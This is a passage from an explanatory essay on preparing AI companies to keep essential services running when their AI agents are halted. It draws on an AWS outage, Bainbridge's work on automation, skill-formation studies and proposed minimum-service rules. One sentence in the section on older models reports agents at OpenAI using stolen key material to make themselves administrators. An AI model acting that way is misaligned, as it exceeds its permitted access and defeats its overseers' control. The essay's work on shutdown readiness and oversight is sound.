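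The same fault could have occurred in other regions, so AWS switched off the automation in every region by 5:38 a.m. It was running again everywhere by October 28. For most of that time the team could not readily add capacity, but Howard said this was acceptable because the team plans DynamoDB's capacity weeks or months ahead. People did the urgent repair by hand and put off much of the rest. That worked because the designers had made it possible to "freeze the world in place" without stopping the database.

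Recovery was harder in EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines. Machines already running stayed healthy, but the software that manages the physical servers must keep renewing a short lease on each server. It needed DynamoDB to do so, and the leases began to expire during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, there were so many leases to renew that attempts timed out, and each failure put another attempt in the queue. AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting the management software, and by 5:28 it had renewed all the leases. But other backlogs had built up by then, and EC2 did not recover fully until 1:50 p.m., more than 11 hours after the DynamoDB repair.

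Redshift, a data-analysis service, took even longer to recover. When credentials on some of its machines expired, automated software tried to replace the machines, but EC2 could not start new ones. Staff finished restoring the affected customers' systems at 4:05 a.m. on October 21, more than a day after they had repaired DynamoDB.

AWS's engineers had built and operated the failed system themselves. Howard's team also used Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, to compare logs from three systems and check the corrected program before switching it back on. A company that had halted all its AI would have to do that work more slowly, and perhaps on code that no employee had written.

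### Why people lose the ability to take over

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Bainbridge explained why the people who supervise an automatic system may be unable to take over its work. The paper is mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft.

Physical skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may control the plant like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people recall quickly only what they use often. They also learn how a plant behaves mostly by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. An automated plant may run well at first because its supervisors used to operate it by hand, but the next generation of supervisors never acquires those skills.

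Even a skilled person needs time to learn the current state of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly has to act without that preparation, usually when something is already wrong and the job needs more skill than normal. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control. An agent that repairs the same failing job every night could hide a software fault in the same way.

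*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment on whether AI help impairs programmers' learning. Its 52 participants, nearly all with at least four years of coding experience, did two short tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half could ask a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

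The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work. The largest gap was in debugging, the skill people would need most after a halt. Participants without AI had run into more errors and had to solve them on their own. The AI group finished in about 23 minutes on average and the other group in about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

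Participants' speed and scores seemed to depend on how they used the assistant. The four who left all the coding to it were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, but scored 39%. The seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the second group may have scored higher because they were more curious.

The experiment measured how well people learned something new in about an hour, not how much experienced engineers forget over several years. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to impair learning more than a chat assistant does, because agents require less thought from the user, but they did not test this. Other trials have found effects in both directions. The review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one with 211 participants in which access to an assistant raised later unaided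 test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, mainly among people who had asked it to explain concepts. In other trials, with 1,222 participants in total, AI help lowered later unaided performance, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

Handing a whole task to an agent is more like asking for a solution than asking for an explanation, so the less favourable results are probably the better guide to working with agents. AI companies still employ many engineers who learned to debug before agents existed. But if Bainbridge is right, a company could pass a test of manual operation this year and fail it a few years later without changing its official procedures.

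### What a company can prepare

The most obvious preparation is to keep a minimum crew. Google's *Being On-Call* calculates that a team needs at least eight engineers at one site, or six at each of two, to keep two people on call at all times with nobody on call more than a quarter of the time. That is enough only for normal conditions, for which Google's *On-Call* sets a target of at most two incidents per shift. After a halt, the crew has to be large enough for the urgent work. In the model, 30 urgent interventions a day take 60 hours of work, so eight people on duty each day could prevent immediate harm, and the company would have about a week to find more people. The crew also needs credentials, repair tools and readable records that don't depend on agents.

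The company can reduce the urgent work by designing for a grace period. It might require that no essential service need an agent's attention within 72 hours of a halt. To meet this target, it could renew certificates earlier, keep more disk space free and plan capacity further ahead, as DynamoDB does. One forgotten 24-hour certificate could cause a service to miss the target, so the company also has to look for exceptions.

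Rehearsed halts are the best way to find them. A company could start by switching off one team's agents for an hour, with the agents ready to return, and work up to switching off all its agents for a day. The useful measurements are how fast the backlog grows, how long repairs take and which services fail first. A rehearsal has to block access to AI, because asking people not to use it may not be enough. In an early pilot by Shen and Tamkin, 35% of the paid participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in a second pilot with stricter warnings.

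Bainbridge recommended letting operators control the plant by hand briefly in every shift, or using simulators where that was impractical. Engineers could similarly handle some of each week's interventions without agents. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge advised that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies instead of specific responses. Automatic shutdown is simpler where it causes little disruption, and a company can switch off a service that nobody needs urgently instead of training people to run it.

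A stricter rule would require a company to show that people can do an essential task without AI before agents take it over. A named crew would have to do the task within the grace period, which is how long it can go undone before causing harm, and repeat the test at regular intervals. If the crew failed, the company would have to train more people, lengthen the grace period or not use agents for the task.

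Perez proposes a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum service during an AI-related interruption. A hospital would still have to triage patients and a bank to authorize payments, but neither would have to restore everything at once. The American continuity rules that Perez examined for health data, electricity and banking do not require organizations to be able to deliver their services without AI. Perez would also have the supervising authority keep a plan for maintaining its own minimum service, so that it could act without the systems it might order a company to stop.

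AI developers could define a minimum service in the same way. It might include security monitoring and the products hospitals rely on, while training and new features are postponed. Perez also recommends keeping copies of essential records offline and testing whether they can be restored. A developer's offline copies should include the instructions for running its own infrastructure, since people may be used to asking an agent instead.

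### Using an older model instead

An older or simpler model could do some of the work. Perez notes that the backup options in the AI Kill Switch Act include "an earlier version". In the backlog model, suppose an older AI model can handle 70 of the 100 daily interventions if a person spends 15 minutes approving each one. The approvals take 17.5 hours a day and the other 30 interventions take 60 hours, so keeping up takes ten people instead of 25.

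The main objection is that the substitute may share the fault that made the halt necessary. Two models from one developer may have learned the same bad behavior from similar training. Even an unrelated model could use what the halted agents left behind. This happened at OpenAI in July, when agents running a different model used stolen key material to make themselves administrators.

Who takes over the agents' work depends on the reason for the halt. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June after a US government order, the government's stated concern was a way around the models' safeguards, so older models were a reasonable replacement. An older model also makes sense if a fault first appeared in the latest round of training. But if intruders or agents have compromised the infrastructure, no model should have broad access until people have cleaned it up. A substitute can also work under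 tighter limits, with a short list of permitted actions and no access to credentials.

Human approval provides less protection than the calculation implies. Bainbridge pointed out that a person cannot check a computer's decisions in real time if the computer decides faster and takes more factors into account. People also find it almost impossible to keep watching for rare faults beyond about half an hour. A company should therefore set its minimum crew on the assumption that every model is halted, and not count on having a usable substitute.

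### What the preparations cost

Critics can fairly object to the expense of these preparations. At an assumed $500,000 each, the 21 people in the model would cost about $10.5 million a year to do work that agents do faster. Rehearsals interrupt research and may cause outages. A company that pays for staff and rehearsals could fall behind one that doesn't.

The salaries are modest for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing, and the crew can do useful work between halts. The preparations also make each halt less disruptive, so managers can order one on weaker evidence. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need people to step in, might need the largest investment in training those people. Without a fallback, the disruption a halt would cause can become a reason not to order it. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would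 have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The requirement was sensible, but a company that had neglected its fallbacks could have used it to argue against shutting down.

A more serious problem is that people can take over only a system they can follow. Bainbridge observed that for people to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a pace they can follow, even when these are less efficient. AI companies are moving in the other direction. Venkat Venkataramani, who runs OpenAI's applied infrastructure, told Every that a year's worth of incidents could soon occur in a week. In the model, that 52-fold increase would mean 5,200 interventions a day and a crew of 1,300.

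No company is likely to keep that many engineers in reserve. If most of the extra incidents came from changes the agents made, a freeze on changes would stop most of them within days, and a small crew could maintain a minimum service. If they came from systems that need constant attention even when nobody changes them, people could not take over at all, and the company would have to simplify those systems before depending on agents to run them.
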